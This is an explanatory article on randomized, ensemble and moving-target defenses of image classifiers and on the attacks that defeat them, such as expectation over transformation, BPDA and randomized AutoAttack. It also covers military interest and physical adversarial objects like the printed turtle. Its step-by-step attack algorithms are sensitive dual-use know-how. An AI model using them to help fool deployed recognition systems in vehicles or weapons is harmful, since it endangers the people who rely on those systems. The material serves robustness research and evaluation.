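# Randomized, ensemble and moving-target defenses of machine-learning models, and the attacks that average over their randomness

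## What randomized, ensemble and moving-target defenses are

A randomized defense protects a machine-learning model against deliberately altered inputs by making the model's output depend on chance. The same photograph, submitted twice, may go through different random transformations or different models and receive different labels. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or picks one of them at random for each input. A moving-target defense changes the deployed model, either between queries or over a longer period, so that an attacker faces a variant they have not studied. A system that picks one of ten models at random for each image fits all three definitions. Most of the research concerns image classification and object recognition. Some of the interest comes from armed forces, which use such software on images that an enemy has reason to tamper with.

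### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Given a classifier f and an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, often with a cap ε on how much any pixel may change. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. The change can be physical. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, point to paper stickers that mislead road-sign classifiers, and to stickers on the road that could fool the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot and make the car steer toward the opposite lane.

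The standard method for finding δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the error fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. If the total change to the image now exceeds the permitted size, the attacker brings it back to the limit. The attacker repeats this process, often for tens or hundreds of steps.

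Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure means little unless the attack is stated, because almost any model looks robust under a weak attack.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and can try. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defenses on it. For a randomized defense, this means the attacker knows the model, its weights and the distribution of the randomness, but not the next random draw. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or build a copy of the model. Many realistic attackers fall in between. For instance, *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes tests with a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the defense, the architecture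 and the kind of training data but not the exact weights.

Small practical details can change which category an attacker falls into. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, imagines an intruder who wears patterned glasses to get past a face-recognition gate. If the intruder can only test the glasses in front of the guard, each failure risks arrest, but if the gate's software is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test glasses at home until a pair works.

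An attacker without access to the real model uses a surrogate, a model they build or already have, and attacks that instead. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made against the surrogate also fool the target. Transfer is unreliable, but attackers can improve it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, raised the success rate against unknown models by randomly varying the input while they built the attack.

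Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the attack's gradients are missing, wrong or noisy, while adversarial examples still exist. PGD stalls and the measured accuracy rises, but it falls again when an attacker finds another way to get a useful gradient. Randomness can cause gradient masking because a gradient computed on one random draw can be a poor guide to the next. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. The best-known adaptive attack on randomized defenses is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result over the defense's random choices instead of the result of a single draw.

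### Where the chance enters, when it is drawn, what stays secret

These defenses can randomize the input, the network or the choice of model. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classification. Purification adds noise to the input and then removes noise with a generative model before the classifier runs. Inside the network, stochastic activation pruning randomly drops some of the neurons in each layer, with weighted probabilities. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) adds a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) to the trained weights at each request, which requires only one trained model. In *MTDeep* (2017), the defender holds several networks of different types and draws one per input. The defender sets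 the probabilities by solving a game in which it commits to a mixture and the attacker responds, so it can draw an easily attacked network less often than the others.

Most of these defenses make a new random draw for every query, but from a distribution that never changes. In a 2019 research agenda that reports no experiments, Goodfellow explains how an attacker can exploit this. If a fixed classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images, an attacker can submit ordinary images until one is misclassified, which takes about 50 tries, and then keep resubmitting that image. Over 10,000 submissions, the error rate is about 99.5%. A randomized classifier may not repeat a mistake, so the attacker has to keep a running estimate of how often each candidate image fails, which slows the attack. But if there is an image for which the true label is not the most probable output, repeating that image produces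 errors at least half of the time, however long the system runs. Goodfellow concluded that the model has to keep changing after deployment.

*Morphence* (2021) describes one such defense. The defender generates a pool of models from a base model, answers queries from the pool, and after a fixed number of queries replaces the whole pool with a new one prepared in advance. Song and colleagues instead give each deployed system its own models. A car leaves the factory with a base model that attackers may well obtain. While its computer idles, it makes several copies of the model, randomly perturbs each copy's weights and retrains them. The retrained copies vote on each image, and strong disagreement among them flags a possible attack, which a human can review. The car can later replace these copies with new ones.

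These defenses also differ in what they must keep secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defense that draws per query from a public distribution keeps only the next draw secret. Other defenses hide much more. The dissertation *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* describes MoNet, which encrypts the pixels under a random key, a lasting secret that could be stolen. In their other scheme, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi keep a pool of models and let the attacker have only one of them.

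| Defense | Where the chance enters | When the draw happens | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Input | Per query | The next draw |
| Encrypting pixels under a key | Input | Once, when the key is set | The key |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Activations | Per query | The next draw |
| Noise on trained weights | Weights | Per query | The next draw |
| One of a few known networks | Choice of model | Per query | The next draw |
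| One of a hidden pool | Choice of model | Per query | The rest of the pool |
| Pool that expires after a query budget | Weights and choice of model | Per query, with a new pool per period | The current pool |
| Models retrained on each vehicle | Weights | Per deployment, renewable | The retrained models |

The last column matters most, because two defenses with equal robust accuracy are not equally good if one achieved it against an attacker who knew everything except the random draw and the other against an attacker who had never seen the models. Published figures often mix these cases. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reported that nobody had yet evaluated moving-target defenses for machine learning under different threat models, or compared them with one another.

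### The origin in network security

Moving-target defense came to machine learning from computer networks. Its premise is that perfect security is impossible, so the defender keeps changing the features that an attacker must learn before striking, such as network addresses, port numbers, memory layouts and operating systems. The attacker's information goes out of date, and the attacker has to start again. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, traces the ingredients to work on redundancy in the 1970s. It dates the field's growth from 2009, when the US government's networking research program emphasized the concept. Designers of these defenses must decide what to move, how, and when, and these questions are similar to the ones in the table above.

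Researchers have tried moving-target defense on military vehicles and aircraft. Route Fifty's *Defending against attacks on vehicle networks* (2021) and the U.S. Army's *New cybersecurity technique keeps hackers guessing* describe a learning system, built by Army researchers, that chooses how often an in-vehicle network should shuffle its addresses and how to divide the bandwidth. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft* describes a harder case, the MIL-STD-1553 data bus, which connects radar, flight controls and the head-up display on many military aircraft and has only 31 addresses. In Sandia's experiment, two devices exchanged messages and occasionally changed both their addresses on a coded signal. A team at Purdue University trained a neural network on the logs to predict the next addresses. Against the first shuffling routine it scored 0.9,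 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance, and it could predict three changes ahead. Against a more dynamic routine it scored 0.2. So 31 addresses can be enough if the attacker cannot learn the pattern, but a shuffle that looks random to its designers can be largely predictable to an attacker who trains a model on the logs.

The analogy with models breaks down when the attacker guesses wrong. A packet sent to an old address does not reach its target, and a blind guess at one device's address on the Sandia bus would succeed about 3% of the time. An adversarial example made for the wrong model can still fool the one in use. Song and colleagues built examples against their base model and tried them on newly trained models, which they fooled between 7% and 17% of the time. A defender can push the 3% toward zero by using more addresses, but training more models on the same data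 does not obviously reduce the chance that an example transfers to whichever one is used, because the models have learned much the same thing.

Song and colleagues also point out that when a defense draws from three to six networks the attacker knows, the attacker may find one example that fools all of them, so it no longer matters which network the system draws. Their own design tries to exploit the fact that adversarial examples don't always transfer between models. If each example fools only a minority of the retrained models, the majority vote is still right. This works as long as the attacker doesn't know the retrained models, and stealing them would require physical access to the car. Song and colleagues set this case aside because someone with such access has more direct ways to do harm.

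### Why armed forces find the idea attractive

That exclusion is reasonable for a family car but fits a battlefield poorly, where equipment falls into enemy hands and the enemy is interested in the hundreds of identical units still in service. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point for the Pentagon's cybersecurity information center CSIAC, lists the capture of a hardened device among the ways an adversary can probe a model's inputs and outputs. It also describes a small transfer experiment in which the evaluators treated one face-recognition network as the deployed system and another, with a different architecture and separate training data, as the enemy's stand-in. They attacked the stand-in with a simple one-step method and fed the results to the deployed network. Over 100,000 image pairs,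 the attack did substantial damage.

Bastian lists ensemble learning, limits on probing and "gradient hiding" as countermeasures to such attacks, and marks the last as useful against both white-box and black-box attackers. Gradient hiding is hard to tell apart from gradient masking, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know the details get around it. Bastian mentions added noise only as protection for training data. The briefing is therefore good evidence of the military problem and of official interest in ensembles, but it does not recommend a moving-target defense.

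Models in the field are also difficult to replace. A factory model normally stays the same until the next software upgrade, and until then an attacker can study one copy and use the result against all of them. For an army, the wait may be long because a new model needs new data, and Ananthram Swami of the Army Research Laboratory noted in AFCEA's *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning* that the Army often has extremely limited training data. A defense that varies by itself is appealing because it needs neither new data nor a visit to a depot. But the laboratory's researchers said in the same article that white-box attacks with enough running time almost always succeed, whatever the defense.

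Randomized defenses are based on the hope that attackers cannot prepare for an unpredictable target. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2018) explained that randomness is meant to make classification unpredictable and "presumably harder for the adversary to control". Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi made a stronger claim, that randomness within an "army" of networks "completely eliminates the possibility of perfect knowledge acquisition".

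Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker one complete network out of a pool of ten, all trained on the same images from different random starting weights. A network drawn at random from the pool, or a majority vote of the whole pool, then classified the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a moderate cap on the change (ε = 0.03), the network the attacker held was 43.5% accurate. The random draw was 71.7% accurate and the vote 84.8%, about the same as with no attack. With changes so large that people had trouble recognizing the objects, the three figures were 15.8%, 58.1% and 66.5%. The protection was weaker on German traffic signs, which they attributed to the pool's networks being more alike.

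These gains against that attacker are real, but they come from the nine networks the attacker did not have. The random draw adds little, since the vote, which involves no draw, did better than the random pick. In a further test, the attacker worked against the same ensemble that made the predictions, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to roughly zero. Zhou and colleagues credit the weight-noise scheme with raising accuracy by as much as 74.2%, but that gain holds under even narrower conditions. The scheme did best against attacks that stop as soon as the image crosses the model's decision boundary, where a small change to the weights is enough to push the image back. When the attacker continued past the boundary in targeted attacks, a single noisy network did no better than the original.

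If each device carries one network from the pool, an enemy who captures a device is roughly in the position that Zhou and colleagues assumed. But a device that draws a different network for each image has to carry the whole pool, so an enemy who captures it gets every network.

Vendors and program offices have made few public claims that randomness protects a recognition system in service. The nearest equivalents are research papers. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the Huntsville contractor PeopleTec and Auburn University propose ensembles and multispectral imagery, but no moving-target defense, to protect models that classify overhead images. Researchers have continued to propose moving-target ensembles, including *HybridMTD*, which has a co-author at the National Research Council of Canada. In the study closest to military use, *Toward Effective Moving Target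 Defense Against Adversarial AI* (2021), Martin, Fan and colleagues had forward-deployed systems in mind and reported that their strategy was ineffective against a white-box adversary.

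## How expectation over transformation attacks a randomized defense

To use expectation over transformation (EOT), an attacker needs to know only the distribution of a defense's random draws, which a white-box attacker does. The attacker prepares one altered image that works on average over that distribution and uses it against every future draw. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then applied it to published randomized defenses.

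### The objective and its gradient

Write L(f(x + δ), y) for the loss, the measure of the model's error that PGD tries to raise. Under a randomized defense, the classifier receives t(x + δ) instead, where t is a transformation drawn from a distribution T. The letter t can stand for a random resize, for added noise or, with small changes of notation, for a random choice inside the network. The loss now varies from draw to draw, so the attacker maximizes its average:

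max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], with t drawn from T

PGD needs the gradient of this average. Suppose T contains n transformations with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and write L₁, …, Lₙ for the loss under each. The average loss is p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ. The probabilities do not depend on the image, so they act as constants, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

∇(p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ) = p₁∇L₁ + … + pₙ∇Lₙ

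The gradient of the expectation therefore equals the expectation of the gradient. The same holds for continuous distributions under mild conditions, with an integral in place of the sum. T is often too large to list, but the attacker can draw a few transformations, compute an ordinary gradient through each, and average them. This average is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expectation.

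The identity assumes that the image does not affect the probabilities. This assumption fails for stochastic activation pruning, where a neuron's chance of being kept depends on how strongly it responds to the image. The exact gradient then has a second term for the change in the probabilities, and an attacker who only averages gradients omits it.

Some defenses average over their randomness before choosing a label, which changes what the attacker should average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes a defense that runs the random process many times, averages the classifier's raw scores, and picks the label with the highest average. The matching attack also averages the scores, over a limited number of runs, and then takes the gradient of the loss on that average.

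The average loss is also only a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a high chance of a wrong answer. In a two-class problem, the model errs once the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the true class) exceeds about 0.69. Suppose one altered image has a loss of 10 under the first of two equally likely transformations and 0.1 under the second, and another image has a loss of 1.5 under both. The first image has the higher average loss, 5.05 against 1.5, but it fools the model only half the time, while the second image fools it every time. This is one reason researchers have built separate attacks for defenses that pick one of a few models at random.

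### The algorithm

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Draw K transformations from T, apply each to the current image, and compute the gradient of the loss through each.
3. Average the K gradients.
4. Move every pixel by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its averaged gradient.
5. Project the image back within the cap ε, as in ordinary PGD.
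6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, with new draws each time, until the loss stops rising.
7. Classify the finished image under fresh draws that played no part in the attack, and record how often the model errs.

Step 7 matters because attack software that stops at its first success may stop on a lucky draw. Suppose a half-finished image fools the model on 30% of draws. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one success is 97%. If the software saves that image and moves on, the image has a 30% chance of working in the final test, although further steps might have raised it to 90%. This makes the defense look stronger than it is.

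*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging the gradient over many model runs, rather than using the same number of runs to repeat a noisy attack and average the results, because an iterative attack only succeeds when its gradient is stable.

### Averaging over draws and over steps

Suppose a defense picks one of two transforms with equal probability, and the image has just two pixels. At the current image, the gradient of the loss is (1, 3) under the first transform and (1, −3) under the second, so the average is (1, 0). Raising the first pixel increases the loss under both transforms. Raising the second increases it under one and decreases it equally under the other, so it doesn't help on average. An attacker who uses a single draw gets (1, 3) or (1, −3), each more than 70 degrees from the average gradient.

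With K draws, the first coordinate of the average is always 1. The second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3/√K, which is 3 at K = 1, 1 at K = 9 and 0.5 at K = 36. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. The attacker could avoid the noise here by computing both gradients and averaging them, and could do the same with all ten gradients against a defense that picks one of ten known networks.

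Many small steps also average out the noise. For example, 36 steps of length s, each with a single draw, move the first pixel by a total of 36s and the second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 × √36 × s = 18s. One step of length 36s with K = 36 also moves the first pixel by 36s, and it moves the second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 36s = 18s. The two are equivalent as long as the gradient barely changes along the way.

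More steps are a weaker substitute for more draws per step in standard PGD, which keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the second pixel's gradient in the example were instead 4 under one transform and −2 under the other, the average would be 1, so the pixel should go up. With one draw per step, the sign is positive half the time and negative the other half, so the pixel makes no progress on average, however many steps the attacker takes. With K = 9 draws per step, the averaged gradient has the right sign about 75% of the time, the wrong sign 9% of the time, and is zero otherwise. With K = 36, it has the right sign about 97% of the time.

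Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested how far steps can replace draws. They measured an attack's computation as the number of steps times the number of draws per step. The first defense they tested rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. They compared 50 steps of one draw each with 10 steps of five draws each, so both attacks used 50 gradient computations. Both succeeded on every image, and on 99% when the attacker had to force a particular wrong label.

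Gao and colleagues then reran five published attacks that had used between 4,000 and 100,000 gradient computations per image. With a single draw per step and no more than 40,000 computations, every attack succeeded on at least 96% of the images. They concluded that these defenses had too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD, and that EOT is worth the extra computation only when a defense is more random than these were.

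More recent defenses are sometimes tested at several values of K. *DRIFT* (2025) reports attacks on a randomized defense with K = 5, 10 and 20. When the input change was capped at ε = 1/255, robust accuracy fell by about 6 points between K = 5 and K = 20. With ε between 4/255 and 8/255, it fell by about 19 points. At 8/255, going from K = 10 to K = 20 lowered it by more than 6 points, so an evaluation that stopped at K = 10 would have overstated the defense's robustness.

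Even a perfect average over the defense's randomness can leave a rough loss surface, where the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) addresses this by also averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image. In tests with up to 32 samples of each kind, the two kinds of averaging worked better together than either did alone.

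### Steps without a useful gradient

EOT assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient through each transformation. Some defenses include a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or rounding. For these, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, which computes the network's output. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient from the output back to the pixels, the attacker replaces the step without a useful gradient with a smooth substitute.

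The simplest case is a preprocessing step g whose output looks much like its input, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker treats its derivative as 1 and uses

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest eighth. A pixel at 0.55 becomes 0.5, and small changes to it don't change the output, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stalls. With BPDA, the attacker takes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original pixel. If that gradient points toward a higher value, steps of 0.005 take the pixel to 0.555, 0.560 and 0.565. The third step crosses the rounding threshold at 0.5625, so a total change of 0.015 in the pixel changes the classifier's input by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625.

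The smooth substitute must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it in both directions, the attack on one defense failed completely and the attack on another was many times less effective, probably because the attacker then computes gradients for images that the classifier never receives. BPDA's approximate gradients make each step less accurate, so it often takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

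To combine BPDA with EOT, the attacker runs the random transformation forward K times, takes the gradient at each output, and averages the K gradients. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, did this against Deeplab v2, a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, protected by random JPEG compression, blur, color jitter or grayscale conversion. All four transformations helped substantially against an attacker who ignored them. Against ten-draw EOT, with BPDA's simple case for the JPEG step, compression and blur helped only marginally, and color jitter and grayscale conversion did not help at all.

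BPDA with EOT also became the usual attack on purification, and *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes it as the default. A purified image is meant to look like the original, so treating the derivative of the purification step as 1 is reasonable. This is still an approximation, and a defense may withstand the attack only because the gradient estimate is poor.

### The randomized version of AutoAttack, and what a test costs

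Researchers who attack their own defenses often choose weak settings, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and, at fixed checkpoints, halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. One version uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can shrink to zero when the model's scores are very large. The other avoids this by using a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient and instead makes random changes to the image, keeping those that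 help.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomized models. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at every step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB because it produces images almost exactly on the model's decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the right label.

An evaluation of nine randomized models from three papers found robust accuracy below the published figure for all nine, and more than 10 points below it for seven. In six of the nine, the randomness had so little influence that the attack images were made on a fixed version of the model, without averaging, and reused on the randomized one. Only the other three results come from averaging over the randomness, with drops of 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 points.

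One such test takes 28,000 passes through the model per image. Auto-PGD runs 100 steps with 20 gradients each, for each of two losses, which makes 4,000 gradients. Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, so Auto-PGD takes 8,000 passes. Square Attack runs 1,000 steps with 20 forward passes each, which adds 20,000. Testing 1,000 images therefore takes 28 million passes, or about four hours on hardware that runs 2,000 passes a second. Checking each finished image on 100 fresh draws adds less than half a percent to the total.

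The total computation grows quickly if each pass is slow. Croce and Hein tested the slowest defense on 1,000 images instead of the full test set because of the computation required. The K draws within a step can run in parallel if the graphics processor has enough memory, but the steps have to run one after another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), going from one draw to five made an attack much stronger. Going from five to ten added little but greatly increased the running time, because the extra draws did not fit in memory together. A defender can increase the attacker's computation in this way, but an attacker who prints a pattern for a vehicle does that computation only once, before the pattern reaches the system.

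The randomized AutoAttack has been less reliable than the standard one. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* describes a version that contains only the two forms of Auto-PGD, and it ran both this and the standard package and reported the lower accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced one cause to how the code selects its final image, a problem that step 7 of the algorithm is meant to prevent. Choosing images by their results over 20 evaluations lowered the measured accuracy by up to 10 points. The corrected figures were close to those from plain PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws, which needs only 200 gradient computations per image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT generally beat AutoAttack against purification, by a wider margin as the defense added more noise.

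Attack libraries can also omit the averaging by default. In adversarial-attacks-pytorch, Auto-PGD uses one random draw per step unless the user changes the setting.

### The printed turtle and baseball

EOT came out of a dispute about whether adversarial examples mattered outside the computer. By 2017, several researchers had found that images made to fool a classifier stopped working after a small change of angle, distance or lighting, which suggested that classifiers that used real cameras were fairly safe. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded by including those changes in the optimization. To limit the visible difference, their attack subtracts a penalty for the average color difference between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, instead of capping the change to each pixel.

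They started with flat images. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked a wrong label at random and optimized the image to receive that label under random scaling (0.9 to 1.4 times), rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), brightness, noise and position. The target was InceptionV3, a standard classifier they had full access to. They then tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations.

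For solid objects, the attacker controls the surface pattern, and the transformation is rendering the object in some pose. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant, so its gradient is easy to compute. Each step of the attack averaged over 40 poses, reusing up to 32 from the previous step because new poses were slow to render. The experiments used ten 3D models, with 20 random target labels for each.

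Finally, they printed two objects in color on a commercial 3D printer, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They widened the distribution to include camera noise, stronger lighting changes and the printer's large color errors. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

| Test | Attacker's chosen label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
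|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph. The attack's success varied widely across the rendered objects, and it worked poorly on some. The printed results come from two objects and one classifier whose weights the attackers had, and the simulated camera distances ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. Even so, a single fixed pattern worked across photographs that nobody could have predicted exactly. The 2017 paper concludes that if such patterns exist, randomly transforming the input does not make a classifier secure.

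### What a physical attack already covers

A painted or printed object appears in camera images at many sizes and positions, so an attacker has to prepare for that variation even if the system has no randomized defense. Randomly resizing or shifting the image changes the classifier's input much as moving the camera would. A defense that changes the image's size by up to 10% stays within the 0.9 to 1.4 range of scales that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used for their flat images.

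Arnab and colleagues provide the best support for this argument, though their experiments were digital. They ran Deeplab v2 at 50%, 75% and 100% of full resolution and measured how much of its normal score remained under attack. At full resolution, the network kept 100% of its score under an attack computed at half resolution, 16.8% under one computed over all three sizes together, and 15.5% under one computed for full resolution alone. Preparing for several sizes therefore weakened the attack only slightly. They also describe an experiment with printed road signs in which a sign made from a photograph taken at 0.5 meters fooled a detector at that distance but not at 1.5 meters, and a sign made from a photograph taken at 1.5 meters did the opposite. That attacker had not optimized over distance, and random resizing might well have stopped those signs.

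The argument has limits even for size and position. The defender's changes come on top of the camera's. If the object already appears at 0.9 to 1.4 times its normal size and the defense rescales it by 0.8 to 1.25, it reaches the classifier at 0.72 to 1.75 times normal size, and EOT gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker chose. A random crop can also cut off part of the pattern, whereas the flat images in the 2017 tests always stayed fully in the frame.

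It is weaker still for defenses that do not imitate a change of viewpoint. Arnab and colleagues made attacks for one kind of random transformation and tried them on a network protected by another. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Against random grayscale conversion, an attack made for that transformation left a score of 13.6, while one made for JPEG compression left 50.0. Against JPEG compression, the attack made for grayscale left 17.4, about the same as the 19.7 left by the attack made for JPEG. An attack made for one kind of randomness sometimes works against another, but it is hard to predict which.

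So random resizing probably adds little protection against an object already optimized over distance and angle, at least when the defense stays within the same range. Neither study tested this directly with a printed object and a randomized defense. If the defense goes beyond that range, an attacker who knows about it can add its transformations to the distribution T. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger and more visible change to the object, which matters more to someone who needs the change to go unnoticed than to someone painting a pattern on a truck. A defender can always make T too wide for any attack, for example by replacing every pixel with a random value, but this also prevents the classifier from recognizing objects.

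## What can be proved about randomness and robustness

A defense can use randomness in two ways. It can keep a random draw secret, such as which of ten networks will classify the next image, so that the attacker has to choose an attack before the draw happens. Or it can use random draws to estimate an average, as a pollster does by sampling voters. The average is a fixed number, and the defender could publish it without weakening the defense.

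The theorems about secret draws compare randomized classifiers with fixed ones, and they usually assume that an attacker can find the strongest attack. The theorems about averages give a numerical guarantee for a particular image that holds against every attack within a stated size, known or not.

### The game, and the case of two models

Theorists treat a secret draw as a game. The defender moves first and chooses a set of models and the probability of drawing each one. The attacker sees all of this and picks one permitted change δ for each image. Only then does the system draw a model. The attacker tries to maximize the adversarial risk, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

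R = E[max over permitted δ of P(the drawn model misclassifies x + δ)]

The maximum comes before the probability because, as in EOT, the attacker must choose one δ for all possible draws. An attacker who saw the draw first could tailor δ to the drawn model, and the risk would be the average of the models' individual risks. Keeping the draw secret can lower the risk by at most the difference between these two quantities.

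Suppose there are two models, A and B, which both classify an unaltered image correctly, and the system flips a fair coin between them. The gain depends on which changes the attacker can find:

| Changes available to the attacker | A alone | B alone | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change fools only A, another fools only B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A single change fools both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One change fools A, and nothing fools B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

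In the first row, the attacker has to guess the coin flip and is wrong half the time. In the second, the coin flip makes no difference. In the third, the defender would do better by always using B.

The 50% is an average over many draws. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) define risk as this kind of average in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, so it does not account for the attacker in Goodfellow's agenda who keeps resubmitting an image.

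### The claim that randomness always helps

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved the best-known result in favor of random choice. They modeled a two-class task as a game in which the attacker faces a small penalty, λ, for attacking. In one version, the penalty is proportional to the share of images the attacker changes. Without a penalty, the game can have a trivial stable outcome, in which the attacker pushes every image as far as possible toward the other class and the defender cannot improve.

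When the attacker is penalized for changing images, it changes only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A strip next to the boundary then contains only images from the class on the other side. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip, but this moves the boundary, so the attacker changes different images and the defender has to reply again. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pair of fixed strategies is stable in this game.

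They then proved that for any fixed classifier h₁, some mixture has a strictly lower risk after subtracting the attacker's penalty. The defender finds the best attack on h₁ and the classifier h₂ that performs best against that attack, then uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. The result holds whenever α is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ. If the penalty is small, say λ = 0.01, the theorem covers only mixtures that use h₁ more than 99% of the time. It doesn't guarantee a minimum gain, and it requires the defender to find h₂ exactly, which nobody can do for a neural network.

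Their practical version mixed two networks. They trained the first on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and used it 80% of the time. They trained the second normally, on images altered to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, with changes capped at 0.031, they reported 55% robust accuracy, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They noted that the method had no certified guarantee.

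These figures are hard to reconcile with a later finding. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that an attacker can fool the second network on every image (an adversarial risk of 1). Suppose the first network is as robust as the single network and can be fooled on 58% of images. An attacker who targets the first network on those images and the second on the rest causes errors at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 55% of the time, so the mixture's robust accuracy is at most 45%.

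The 55% must then have come from an attack that missed many of the changes that work. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), also by Dbouk and Shanbhag, proves that PGD may miss changes that fool a randomized ensemble, even when the models are linear. With their own attack, they found randomized ensembles of deep networks to be more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

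### The exact condition for a gain

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of the two classifiers, and let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool each classifier separately but cannot fool both with one change. The random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

q > |η₁ − η₂|

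In that case the best mixture is a fair coin flip, and its risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − q). Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier.

For example, if the risks are 0.50 and 0.54 and q is 0.10, the coin flip has a risk of 0.47, three points lower than the better classifier. If the second risk is 0.62 instead, the coin flip has a risk of 0.51, one point higher than the better classifier. A weak model in the pool can therefore raise the risk more than its diversity lowers it. Dbouk and Shanbhag also expect q to be small in practice because adversarial examples transfer between models.

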